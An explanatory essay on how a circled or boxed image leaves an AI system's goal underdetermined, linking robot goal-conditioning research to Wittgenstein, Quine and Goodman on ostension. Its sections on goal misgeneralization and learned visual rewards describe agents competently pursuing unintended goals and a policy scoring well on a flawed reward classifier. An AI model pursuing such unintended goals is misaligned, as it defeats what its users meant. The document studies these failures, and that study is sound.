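# What a marked image fixes about an AI system's goal

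## Setting a goal by marking an image

A person can tell an artificial intelligence (AI) system what to do by showing it a marked image. This is a picture, usually a photograph or camera frame, with a point, circle, box, arrow, sketch or mask on part of it. (A mask colours in a whole region, such as every pixel of one object.) Marking an image helps when the target is awkward to describe in words. *Point What You Mean* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of one bottle among eight identical ones and a bare spot on a tabletop with nothing nearby to describe it by.

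Ordinary software accepts such marks. Google's *Gemini Drops*, a running list of new features in its Gemini assistant, includes circling or drawing on a picture. Adobe's *Image editing just got smarter with AI in Photoshop and Firefly* (2026) describes a tool that lets a user mark an area and type what should appear there, such as flowers or mountains. In robotics, a mark can direct physical movement. With the system in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a person clicks an object in a camera view. The software follows the line of sight from the camera through the clicked pixel to the table's surface, and steers the arm toward a point a fixed height above it.

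Philosophers have long studied a simpler version of this act, called ostensive definition, which means explaining a word by pointing at an example. The difficulty is that any example has a colour, a shape, a location, parts and a kind, and the pointing looks the same whichever of these the speaker means. A marked image has this difficulty and a further one, because a goal also includes something to do. This is called underdetermination, meaning that the evidence leaves several answers open, though one of them may be right.

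### A red mug on a table

Suppose that someone photographs a table, draws a red circle round a red mug that stands left of a plate, and gives the picture to a household robot. The intended goal is whatever outcome that person wants. A candidate goal is any goal that fits the marked images so far, and there are many. They differ little as long as the table stays as it was. By the next day, though, the red mug has moved to the right of the plate, a blue mug stands in its old place, and a tomato lies beside the blue mug. The candidates now come apart:

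- This mug. Only the red mug counts, wherever it is, and an identical one from the same set would be a mistake.
- Any mug. The blue one serves as well as the red one.
- Any red thing. The tomato will do.
- Whatever stands in that spot. The blue mug is now the target, and a candle would be if someone put one there. "That spot" has several readings of its own: left of the plate, a place in the room, or a region of the camera image.
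- The handle. The circle takes in the handle along with the rest, and someone who wants a loose handle glued might draw the same circle.
- The arrangement of the whole table. The circle draws attention to the mug's place beside the plate, and the robot should put the red mug back on the left.
- Pixels that look like this. Anything that puts a red, mug-shaped patch in front of the camera counts, including a printed photograph.

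*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple notation for the problem. A robot must bring a room from a starting state s₀ into any one of a set of acceptable states, S*. It receives a goal specification g = φ(s₀, S*) instead of S* itself, where φ turns the starting state and the acceptable states into a description, a picture or some other signal. Batra and colleagues write that even a goal image, a picture of the state the robot should bring about, "may be underspecified", because objects outside the frame could be anywhere and it is hard to show in a photograph that one thing should be inside another.

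The photograph of the mug gives the robot less than that. It shows s₀, the table as it is, so the circle alone has to convey S*. At least seven different sets of acceptable states could have led a person to draw this circle. Since φ is many-to-one, no procedure can recover S* from g alone. If a robot still chooses one candidate, something besides the marked image determined its choice.

### Three questions that the circle leaves open

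Much of the list concerns which object, part, kind or property the person means. They could mean this mug, mugs in general, redness, the spot or the handle. Some marks narrow this down more than others. A mask that follows the mug's outline at least excludes the plate, but even the tightest outline is the same for "this mug" as for "any mug".

A mark that identifies a target may not specify what the system should do with it. If a mug is circled, the robot might fetch it, keep it where it is, stay away from it or set out a copy of it. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, adopt a definition from psychology in which a goal represents a future object that an organism is committed to "approach or avoid", and a circle could mark an object for either purpose. Designers of marking systems usually add something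 to specify the action. Yu and colleagues pair a box that identifies the object with a short text such as "pick up". Li, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Visual Instruction*, try to replace words with a small drawn language. An arrow means that the robot should move something from the tail to the head. A circle can mark a place to grip, a pivot to turn something about, or a button to press, and a model has to infer which from the rest of the drawing and the scene. The researchers built a set of 15,000 examples to teach models the language.

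It may also be unclear whether the goal concerns the object or its appearance. If the person circles the mug in a photo editor and types "make it blue", the goal concerns only the picture. With the household robot, most people would assume the goal concerns the mug itself. But the robot observes the mug mainly through a camera, and it would nearly always make the same movements whether its goal concerned the mug or the camera's view of it. The two goals can lead to different movements when something can change the view without changing the mug, as the printed photograph does.

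### Policies, goals and rewards

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an extra input, so one trained system can act differently in the same situation depending on what someone asks it to do. For the robot, s might be the current camera image and the angles of the arm's joints, a is the next small movement, and g is the photograph with the circle. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that such a policy is also called a universal policy.

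One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm lets the system act, scores the results, and adjusts the policy so that the total score goes up. The score is the reward. In the plainest goal-conditioned case the reward is 1 when the system has reached the goal state and 0 otherwise. A more graded version measures similarity. Neural networks turn the current image and the goal into lists of numbers, φ(s) and ψ(g) (this φ is unrelated to the one above), and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

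sim(s, g) = φ(s)ᵀψ(g) / (‖φ(s)‖ ‖ψ(g)‖)

Many robot policies learn without any reward, by imitating recorded demonstrations in which a person steers the arm.

Colas and colleagues define a goal in reinforcement learning as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact representation of the goal and R_g is a function that measures progress toward it. In the mug example, the photograph with the circle can supply z_g but not R_g, because nothing in it determines whether a robot that returns with the blue mug has succeeded, half succeeded or failed. R_g has to come from the designer or from a learning process, and each entry in the list of candidates corresponds to a different choice of R_g.

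Training is the period during which an algorithm adjusts the policy, and deployment is the use of the policy afterwards. The training distribution is the set of situations that occur in training, together with how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a change in that mix between training and deployment. For example, the blue mug and the tomato are a distribution shift for a robot if every table in its training had one red mug, always to the left of the plate.

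### Marks as input and marks as training data

A marked image can enter a system at two points, and the reason for its ambiguity differs between them.

In the systems described so far, the mark is an input, the g in π(a | s, g), given at deployment to a policy already built or trained to respond to marks. Its meaning depends on a convention set by that earlier design or training. Sometimes the convention is an explicit geometric rule, as with the clicked pixel above, which is treated as a place on the table. Clicking the rim of a tall mug gives a slightly different result from clicking its base, because the line of sight through the rim meets the table behind the mug. More often the policy learns the convention from demonstrations. The policy in *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) receives an ordered series of unlabelled masks and learns which position stands for the object to grasp, the tool or the container.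 In *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors*, Staley, Pyles and colleagues (2026) colour the target object green and its destination blue, and the accompanying text is always "Pick the object and place it." Green means "pick this up" because about 1,600 demonstrations paired green objects with that movement.

Small choices in training can alter such a convention, even when the user draws an identical box. Yu and colleagues draw their box on the first camera frame only, so the policy must still track what the box refers to when the scene later moves. During training they randomly shifted the marked picture and pasted unrelated image patches over part of whatever was inside the box. With both measures, the robot picked the right egg from a tray in 80% of trials, even when the tray moved by up to 10 centimetres after the marking. Without the random shifts,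 it succeeded in only 20%, which suggests that the policy treated the box as a fixed place in the image. Without the pasted patches, success at picking up unfamiliar objects fell from 92.5% to 60%, because the policy relied partly on what the training objects had looked like. Staley and colleagues avoid the first problem by recomputing the green highlight at every step from the simulator's record of the object's position, so that the highlight moves with the object.

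When marks are input, the policy responds to a circle in a fixed way, which may not be what the person who drew it intended.

Marks can also serve as training data from which a system learns a new goal. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, people draw boxes round the important parts of a frame. A predictor learns from these boxes to map the important regions of new frames, and the policy trains on the frames and maps together. A label on the whole image is a coarser mark. For *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator pressed a button whenever the robot had completed its task. Images from those moments were labelled 1 and other images 0, and a classifier trained on them supplied the reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) had already used this sort of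 classifier, trained on a user's pictures of the finished task. *PAKT* (2026) still uses one, and gives the robot a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output for the current camera image exceeds 0.85.

The ambiguity here lies in the examples themselves, since no convention exists yet for the person to misjudge. If the red mug stands left of the plate in every labelled picture, then "the red mug is in the gripper" and "the thing from the left of the plate is in the gripper" give every picture the same label, and more pictures of the same sort won't distinguish them. Which one the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) gives a small example. Models that learned from people's corrections of a robot arm's movements gave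 weight to the place where a laptop had first stood, and none of them linked that weight to the laptop itself. One model did so after training on examples in which the laptop moved.

When a reward is learned from images, the ambiguity can cause harm at two stages, because the classifier may learn the wrong goal and the policy is then trained to score well on that classifier. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training on learned visual rewards increased both a robot's successes and its wrong-object failures, whereas training on a reward based on the simulator's record of task completion increased only the successes.

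The two routes overlap somewhat. A policy that accepts marks as input usually learned to do so from data, and the data may have been ambiguous about what a circle meant. But by the time a person draws on the photograph, training has settled the meaning, and the person's difficulty is knowing which meaning the policy learned.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. It can happen even when every training reward or label was correct, because the unintended goal did as well as the intended one on the training distribution, and the two lead to different behavior only after the distribution shifts.

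Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended objective, R, which is the reward the agent trained on, from the behavioural objective, R′, which is the reward it appears to optimize after the shift. They say the failure can arise only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some R′ correlates with R in training but diverges from it later. Both conditions are easy to meet, so they think that whether the failure occurs depends mostly on inductive bias. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition from reinforcement learning to any learning system. Two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can both score well on the training data and behave differently on the test data. Which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the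 random initial values of the parameters. They attribute goals from behaviour alone, so an agent "pursues" the spot left of the plate if it reliably and competently goes there, whether or not anything inside it represents that spot as a goal.

A robot that drops the mug or freezes when it sees the tomato has failed at the task, but it has not misgeneralized its goal. Goal misgeneralization also differs from what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification, in which the developer or user gives the system an imperfect stand-in for what they want, such as a reward for red pixels near the gripper. The distinction is less clear when the reward is itself a trained classifier. If the classifier misgeneralizes from its labelled pictures, the policy trained on it has a misspecified reward. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents misgeneralize and toward which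 features, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has compared more than 100 training procedures to study this.

There are four main views of what selects one goal from the many that fit a marked image. The first is that a mark has a target only within an established practice of using such marks, and people or systems outside the practice can take it any way they like. The second is that the learner's built-in sense of which things are similar determines how it generalizes from the example. The third is that some groupings, such as real kinds of thing, are better candidates than others regardless of what anyone thinks about them. The fourth is that the mark picks out whatever the person who drew it intended, so a system that pursues something else has misunderstood.

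## First view: a mark fixes nothing apart from a practice of using it

The case for the first view comes mainly from two twentieth-century philosophers, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Willard Van Orman Quine. Both concluded that when someone points at an example, the gesture and the object together do not determine what the person means. Wittgenstein thought that pointing works within a settled practice, but Quine thought that some questions about what a word refers to have no answer, however established the word's use is.

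### Why adding another sign does not help

In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students at Cambridge in 1933–34, Wittgenstein imagines someone explaining the invented word "tove" by pointing to a pencil and saying "this is tove". A learner could take the word to mean "pencil", "round", "wood", "one" or "hard", and only the learner's later actions show which. If a teacher points to an unfamiliar instrument, calls it a banjo and asks the learner to pick out a banjo from a collection, a learner who picks some other stringed instrument has taken the word to mean "stringed instrument". He need not have interpreted the word in a separate mental act before choosing.

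The household robot is in a similar position with its circled photograph. If it brings back the blue mug, it has taken the circle to mean either any mug or whatever stands in that spot, and we would need another test to tell which.

Wittgenstein argues that the learner of a new word needs more than a picture to go with it. He considers the order "fetch me a red flower from that meadow". The person who hears it has received only words, so perhaps he carries a red image in his mind and compares the flowers with it. Wittgenstein suggests replacing the mental image with a chart that pairs colour words with coloured squares. The person runs a finger from "red" to a square and looks for a flower that matches. Someone could search this way, but the sample is only a coloured square on paper, and he still has to know what to do with it. He might look for a flower of that exact shade, for any reddish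 flower, or for something square. An image is also not always necessary. Someone who obeys the order "imagine a red patch" does not first imagine a red patch to find out what to imagine.

Wittgenstein concludes that whatever accompanies a sign to give it meaning "would for us just be another sign". He thinks a sign gets its meaning from its use. This bears on marked images because people often turn to them when they can't put a goal into words. A box round one of eight identical bottles helps only because the policy already has a way of using boxes.

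The same argument applies to arrows. Someone could read arrows from head to tail and walk left when he sees one pointing right. A second arrow drawn below the first could show him how to read it, but he could read that one backwards too, along with any others added below it. We could declare that the bottom arrow needs no interpretation, but that would be a decision about how to use the column of arrows, and nothing in the bottom arrow's shape requires it. A model trained on the drawn language of Li and colleagues, but with the movements reversed, would move things from an arrow's head to its tail.

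### What a picture leaves open

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines someone pointing to two nuts and saying, "That is called 'two'". The definition is "perfectly exact", yet a learner could take "two" to be the name of this particular group of nuts. Saying "this number is called 'two'" would tell the learner what sort of word it is, but only if he already understood "number". Wittgenstein concludes that pointing explains a word when the word's overall role in the language is already clear. Similarly, someone who hears "this is the king" while looking at a chess piece learns how to use the piece only if he already knows the game, or at least knows what a piece in a game is.

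In marking systems, a short text often serves the same purpose as "number" does here. The words "pick up" beside a box indicate that the box identifies something to grasp. The policy must also have learned how to use those words.

Wittgenstein argues that whether a teacher is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number depends on "what happened before and after the pointing", much as sliding a piece of wood across a board is a chess move only in the course of a game. This is his reply to the objection that the learner doesn't need a language to understand the teacher, and only has to guess which of these he is pointing to. People sometimes attend to the shape by tracing the outline with a finger or screwing up their eyes to blur the colour, and they may attend to the colour by hiding the outline with a hand, but none of these things happens every time. Even if a teacher always traced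 the outline, a learner who watched him could still take the word differently. A mask that follows the outline of the mug is the digital counterpart of the tracing finger. It could mean anything with this shape, or it could be a careful way of indicating this one mug.

A picture also leaves open what anyone should do about the thing it shows. Wittgenstein describes a picture of a boxer in a particular stance. A trainer could use it to show someone how to stand or how not to stand, and a historian could use it to show how a certain man once stood in a certain place. Like the circled photograph, the picture supplies z_g but not R_g, the measure of progress. If sim(s, g) measures how closely a boxer's present posture s resembles the picture g, the first two uses correspond to opposite rewards:

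R_g(s) = sim(s, g)  or  R_g(s) = −sim(s, g)

For the historian, the picture sets no goal, so it comes with no reward at all.

Drawing a line round part of the picture does not settle what the line is for. Wittgenstein notes that a line round an area may keep people in or out, may be part of a game in which the players jump over it, or may show where one person's property ends. He writes that to draw a boundary "is not yet to say what I am drawing it for". Similarly, shoppers circle the catalogue items they want to buy, while proofreaders circle the words they want to remove.

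Another of his examples concerns projection, the rule that connects points in a picture with points in the world. We can easily invent a method of projection by which a drawing of a cube fits a triangular prism. Adding the lines of projection to the drawing only produces a larger picture, which people could again apply in different ways. Robots that work from camera images face a practical version of this problem. A click on the rim of the tall mug picked out a spot on the table behind it only because the software followed the line of sight that far. If the software had stopped at the first surface, the click would have picked out the rim.

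### More examples of the same kind

The learners so far have had one example or very few, but Wittgenstein also describes a pupil who has had many. A teacher trains him to write number series and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When told to keep adding two beyond 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. He understands the order as others would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking along the line from fingertip to wrist. Repeating the gesture would not help, because he would look toward the wrist each time.

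The *Blue Book* has a simpler arithmetical case. A person who writes 1, 4, 9, 16 under 1, 2, 3, 4 has acted in accordance with the rule of squaring, and also with any number of other rules. One of them is

f(n) = n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4),

which agrees with n² for the first four numbers and then gives 49 instead of 25. For any finite list, someone can construct a rule that fits the whole list and continues it however they like.

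The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about predicates, words such as "green" that are true of some things and false of others. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he introduced the word "grue". Given some future time t, an object is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. But the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after t, and examining more emeralds before t cannot favour either prediction.

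Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words one starts with. He was answering the natural objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before t and to green things not examined before t. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen, so for that person the definition of "green" would mention a time.

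Goodman's own solution was a version of the first view. He thought "green" is a better word than "grue" for making predictions because people have often used "green" that way and have not used "grue", a difference he called entrenchment. Entrenchment explains why people who already share a language agree about emeralds, but not why "green" became entrenched in it. Quine later proposed that an innate sense of similarity is responsible.

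A grue-like goal for the robot would be "the red mug until Friday, and after that whatever stands left of the plate". No picture taken before Friday could rule this out. But engineers have little reason to expect a network to learn this goal. They usually worry about rivals that involve ordinary features, such as a colour or a place, that happened to accompany the intended one in every training picture. Goodman's argument shows that no finite set of examples excludes every rival, but not which rivals a given learner is likely to adopt.

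### Quine's rabbit

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist who is trying to learn a language that no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past and a native speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist then tries the word out as a question in many situations and records when people assent and when they dissent. Suppose that they assent to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations in which an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?". Quine argues that this still leaves open what the word refers to:

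1. The match is between two one-word sentences, "Gavagai" and "Rabbit". It leaves open which objects the term "gavagai" is true of. They could be whole rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's history.
2. Pointing cannot decide between these. Anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of a rabbit and to an undetached part of one.
3. The linguist therefore has to ask about sameness and number. He might point to the ear and then to the foot of one rabbit and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" An ear and a foot are different parts of the same rabbit, so the answer ought to tell him whether the word refers to rabbits or to parts.
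4. He has to ask in the native language, and so he needs a translation of "same". But the expression that he takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". A speaker who is talking about parts would then answer yes too.
5. The evidence for any translation of "same" is again what people assent to and dissent from. If the linguist changes his translation of "gavagai", he can change his translation of "same" to compensate, and everything that people say will still fit.

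The table works through three such translations. In each column, the second row makes up for the choice in the first.

| | Translation A | Translation B | Translation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" is true of | rabbits | undetached rabbit parts | rabbit stages |
| The expression for "same" means | is identical to | belongs to the same rabbit as | is a stage of the same rabbit as |
| Ear, then foot, of one rabbit: same gavagai? | yes | yes | yes |
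| One rabbit now and an hour later: same gavagai? | yes | yes | yes |
| Two rabbits side by side: same gavagai? | no | no | no |

A more general version of the argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its entry on Quine, uses what he called a proxy function. This is a rule f that pairs each object with a different one. Quine's example pairs each physical object with its complement, meaning all of space and time except that object. Take any true sentence that applies a predicate P to an object a. Let the name now refer to f(a), and replace P with a predicate P* that is true of f(a) exactly when P is true of a:

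P*(f(a)) if and only if P(a)

In the sentence "the red mug is in the gripper", the words "the red mug" would then refer to everything in the universe except the mug. The words "is in the gripper" would be true of exactly those things whose complements are in the gripper. The two changes cancel out, so the sentence is true in the same circumstances as before. Asking the speaker which she meant would not help, because the linguist could reinterpret her answer in the same way.

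### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

The marked photograph underdetermines the goal. If the mugs' owner wants the red one because it was a present, "this mug" is the right answer, and the robot merely lacks the evidence to know it.

Indeterminacy of reference is a stronger thesis. It holds that there is no fact of the matter about what names and predicates refer to, which, as Nimtz (2005) explains, is different from a claim about the limits of knowledge. Quine had called this the "inscrutability" of reference, a word that suggests a hidden answer, and he later acknowledged that "indeterminacy" would have been better. If he is right, no further information could show the linguist that "gavagai" means rabbits instead of rabbit parts.

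A designer has to worry about underdetermination when the possible goals lead to different behaviour. A robot whose goal is to get this mug will act differently from one whose goal is to get whatever stands in that spot once someone moves the mugs. Grue-like goals also lead to different behaviour after t. The rival translations of "gavagai" do not, because Quine constructed them so that every difference in one word cancels a difference in another. Suppose one engineer describes the robot's goal as getting the mug into the gripper, and another as getting an undetached mug part into the gripper, where "getting a part" means moving the whole mug to which it belongs. Both engineers expect the same movements in every situation, so on the behavioural definition of Shah and colleagues, the robot pursues the same goal under either description.

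The handle on the list of candidate goals is an ordinary alternative to the mug, although it can look like one of Quine's undetached parts. If the handle breaks off and lies on the other side of the table, a robot whose goal is the handle will go there, and a robot whose goal is the mug will not. A good test of whether an ambiguity matters to a designer is whether robots with the two goals would act differently in some possible situation.

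That situation need not have occurred in training. Quine's argument covers everything speakers would be disposed to say in any circumstances, whereas a training set records what happened in some of them. Two goals can therefore fit the training data equally well and still produce plainly different behaviour elsewhere. A designer who concluded from Quine that there is no fact about which goal the robot has learned would be mistaken, and could miss a fault that moving one mug would reveal.

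Quine also proposed a second kind of indeterminacy, which could matter more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that two equally correct methods of translation might give a whole sentence different meanings, even though both let people get along with the language's speakers. If the sentence is an order, there might be no fact about what would count as carrying it out. Quine considered the proxy-function argument a trivial proof of indeterminacy of reference, but he had no proof of this second kind and came to call it a "conjecture". Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, argues that indeterminacy of translation is a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high.

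### How training and custom make pointing work

Wittgenstein thinks pointing can work, even though anyone can misunderstand an explanation. He says a good explanation only has to prevent the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one that someone could imagine. A signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances, although a traveller could in principle read it as pointing the opposite way.

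Training makes the circumstances normal. Wittgenstein distinguishes ostensive definition, which is for people who can already ask what something is called, from the ostensive teaching of small children, who cannot. A child learns "slab" both by hearing the word while an adult points to a slab and by learning to fetch slabs. With different training, he says, the same pointing would have produced a quite different understanding. Speaks (2007), in *Wittgenstein on naming and ostensive definition*, explains that naming presupposes too much skill with language to be its foundation, as an older picture had it, and that the foundation is instead something like custom, or training in certain activities.

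This view fits trained robots rather well. The *Philosophical Investigations* describes a simple language for a builder and his assistant. The builder says "this" while pointing to a stone and "there" while pointing to a place, and the assistant carries the stone to that place. Staley and colleagues built nearly the same language from colours, with green in place of "this" and blue in place of "there".

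The *Blue Book* distinguishes teaching that supplies a rule for the learner to consult, like the chart of colour words, from teaching as a drill that produces a reaction directly. Wittgenstein compares the drill to installing an electrical connection between a switch and a bulb. An engineer can read the rule that converts a clicked pixel into a place on the table, but the policy trained on green and blue highlights was taught by drill. Its correct movements fit many rules, as the series 1, 4, 9, 16 does, and its designers cannot look up which of them it will follow in new cases.

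Training alone also cannot make a reaction correct. Wittgenstein says that training gives only the cause of a person's reaction to a signpost, and that someone goes by a signpost only where people have a custom of using them. Otherwise, thinking that one was following a rule would be the same as following it. If the robot's own reaction determined what the circle meant, the robot could never misread a circle. Something outside the robot makes it a mistake to bring the blue mug when the owner wanted the red one. On the first view, this is how people use circles when they ask for things.

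Wittgenstein writes that an arrow points "only in the application that a living being makes of it", which could be read as excluding machines. A designer does not need to decide whether machines can give arrows a meaning. Even if only people can, a robot can respond to arrows as people do or differently. The designer can therefore use the human practice to judge the robot's behaviour, but not to predict it.

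### Is behaviour the only evidence?

Quine's conclusion depends on a premise that many philosophers reject. In *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference*, Soames (2020) ranks Quine's two doctrines among the most famous and influential of the past fifty years, though they are far from universally accepted. In a separate discussion, he reconstructs one of Quine's routes to the indeterminacy of translation from two premises. The first is that if anything in nature determines which translation is correct, facts about behaviour do. The second is that those facts don't. It follows that nothing in nature does. Soames accepts the second premise but rejects the first. Behaviour is only part of nature, and a critic can point to what goes on in speakers' brains or, as causal theories of reference do, to the causal history that connects a word with rabbits.

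Pagin (1995) quotes Quine's reply to critics who made this complaint, arguing that indeterminacy follows from his behaviourism and thereby reduces the behaviourism to absurdity. Quine agreed that it follows but denied that this is absurd. His reason, given at the start of *Word and Object*, is that language is "a social art" that people learn entirely from cues others can observe too. No one could therefore have taught or learned a difference between two speakers that could never show up in anything they said or did.

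The reply shows only that behaviour is all the evidence a learner gets from other people. It doesn't show that what he learns contains nothing more. A child might already have a strong tendency to think about whole objects, and so come to mean rabbits by "rabbit" even though the evidence never ruled out rabbit parts. The evidence would then underdetermine what the child means, but the child would still mean something determinate.

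Other critics think the thesis is absurd because it seems to imply that people never understand one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Searle as an example and replies that the objection assumes a view of communication that Quine did not share. Quine judged communication by whether conversation goes smoothly and people can often predict each other's reactions, and by that standard it plainly succeeds. This is a reasonable defence of Quine, but smooth interaction so far is a poor test of a robot. If a robot has learned to fetch whatever stands left of the plate, an owner who wants the mug that stands there will notice no problem until someone moves it.

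Engineers can inspect a robot's training data and the numbers inside its network as well as its behaviour, so Quine's restriction on the evidence has less force here than it has for a linguist in the field. Wittgenstein's point about the red flower still applies, however. Suppose that engineers find a layer of the network that becomes active at the mug's position in the image whenever someone has circled the mug. That pattern of activity is another marked image, and it is as ambiguous as the first until they know what the rest of the network does with it. They can investigate this by altering the layer's activity and seeing how the arm's movements change.

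Another objection is to the idea of practice itself. A custom consists of finitely many past uses, and those uses fit more than one continuation. People have drawn many circles round things they wanted, but perhaps never in a case where a blue mug had taken the red one's place. If examples cannot determine how to go on, it is hard to see how a custom made up of examples could.

Wittgenstein answers that people do not usually choose between continuations. When asked why they went on as they did, they soon run out of reasons, and they act without them. They go on in the same way because they have had similar training and respond to it similarly. An explorer trying to interpret an unknown language would also have to start from the behaviour that human beings have in common.

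The first view therefore relies on learners reacting alike as well as on practice, and a network may not react as people do. People drew boxes to indicate the egg for Yu and colleagues' policy, but when trained without random shifts, the policy apparently treated the box as marking a fixed place in the image.

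## Second view: the learner's sense of similarity picks the target

If people react alike to a pointing finger, something in them must make the same continuation seem natural. On the second view, that something is a shared sense of which things are similar. A learner who sees a circled mug extends the mark to whatever seems most like that mug, and pointing works when the teacher finds the same things alike. Quine held both a view of this kind and the thesis about rabbits, since he didn't doubt that people can learn from a few examples when to say "gavagai".

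### Pointing more than once

In "Identity, Ostension, and Hypostasis", an essay in *From a Logical Point of View*, Quine (1953) asks how someone could teach the name of a river, the Caÿster in ancient Lydia, by pointing. Pointing picks out only what is there at that moment. This momentary stage belongs to the river, but also to a body of water that will be partly in the Aegean two days later, and to any number of stranger combinations. Saying "this river" would help only a learner who already understands "river", as with Wittgenstein's "this number".

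Without that word, the teacher can come back two days later, point again, and repeat "This is the Caÿster". Since he is naming one thing on both occasions, the name can't refer to the first stage alone. Pointing at other times and at places up and down the stream eliminates more of the wrong candidates, but never all of them. Quine says the listener chooses among the rest by induction, "aided by his own tendency to favor the most natural groupings".

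A teacher can explain "red" in much the same way, by pointing to red things in various places. Quine considers treating red as a single scattered object made up of all the red things, much as the river is made up of its stages. This treatment fails for shapes. He draws a square divided into smaller squares, triangles and other figures. All the triangles together cover the whole drawing, and so do all the squares, so "triangle" and "square" would name the same object. He concludes that a teacher who repeats "This is the Caÿster" means that he is pointing to the same object again, but a teacher who repeats "This is square" doesn't mean that.

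If the robot's owner circles a red mug in three photographs, the circles don't show whether she means one particular mug or any mug of that kind. The robot can rule out the first reading if the photographs show three different mugs, but both readings remain if they all show the same one.

### Why "yellow" needs a prior standard

Quine argues in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that some standard of similarity must be innate, because all learning from examples requires one. A child who hears "yellow" applied to several things has to work out how reddish, brownish or greenish something can be and still count as yellow. The child can do this only if some shades already seem closer to the samples than others. If all things seemed equally alike, no number of samples would give the child more reason to apply the word to a lemon than to a lump of coal. Animals need such a standard too. An animal rewarded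 for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle.

He also thinks that learning a word is an unusually safe kind of induction. Predicting the weather from past weather depends on nature's regularities, but a child predicting when other people will say "yellow" depends only on their being like the child, since they too learned the word by extending it from samples to whatever seemed similar. In *Word and Object*, Quine describes a teacher who trains someone to say "Red" by approving when the learner is looking at something red. The teacher can tell that it is red because the same kind of light is reaching his own eye. When he teaches "Ouch", he doesn't share the learner's stimulus and must go by a wince or a visible blow.

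Like the teacher of "Red", a person who trains a robot on marked images can see the scene that the camera records. But she and the robot may group the things in that scene differently.

This account partly answers Goodman. *Natural kinds* (2016), a university handout on Quine's essay, explains that people expect the next emerald to be green instead of grue because they see green emeralds as similar. It also says that neither similarity nor kind has a satisfactory definition in terms of the other. For example, similarity comes in degrees, which membership of a kind does not easily capture. This opens the account to the objection that it is circular. If the only evidence that a learner finds two things similar is that he extends words from one to the other, similarity can't explain why he does so. The account needs a separate measure of similarity, and psychologists have tried to provide one.

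### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected that learners bring more than a standard of similarity. In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), he points out that Quine assumed children must learn to individuate apples, which means telling where one apple ends and another begins. "Yellow" doesn't require this, so it should be the easier word to learn. McCarthy says "apple" is in fact easier, and that children are slow to learn colour words despite their parents' efforts. He thinks children are probably born able to divide a scene into objects, or at least learn to do so long before they learn to talk.

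The psychologist Susan Carey (1994) explains in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world* that, on Quine's account, a small child uses "Mama", "red" and "water" in the same way. The child recognizes more Mama, more red or more water, and learns to think about separate objects only by mastering words such as "same" and "another". A baby could therefore say "bottle" at all the right times and still mean something like bottle-stuff. Adults think of spaghetti this way. They tell it from macaroni by the shape of the strands, but they don't usually keep track of individual strands.

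Because such a baby would use the word correctly, researchers need a less direct test. Carey describes one that she and her colleagues published in 1991. They showed two-year-olds an unfamiliar solid object, such as a T-shaped brass plumbing part, and called it a "blicket". The children then chose between a plastic part of the same shape and three small pieces of brass. In other trials the researchers named an unfamiliar substance, such as hair gel with bits of cereal in it, arranged in a distinctive shape. The children then chose between a new substance in the same shape and three small portions of the original. They took "blicket" to apply to the other whole object, but extended the substance names on a different basis.

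Carey concludes that even young infants represent physical objects as individuals, as McCarthy supposed. But she finds evidence that babies under about 11 months may not yet represent more specific kinds, such as cups and bottles, which is closer to Quine's hypothesis. So children seem to start with objects in general and acquire many of the kinds later.

Carey is more cautious about another experiment, in which children as young as 17 months learned a name for a doll. They applied the name to similar dolls if they heard "This is a dax", but only to the original if they heard "This is Dax". They seem to have distinguished an individual from a kind, but Carey notes that they might only have required a closer resemblance in the second case. A circle has no equivalent of the word "a", so it gives even less guidance about whether the owner means this mug or any mug.

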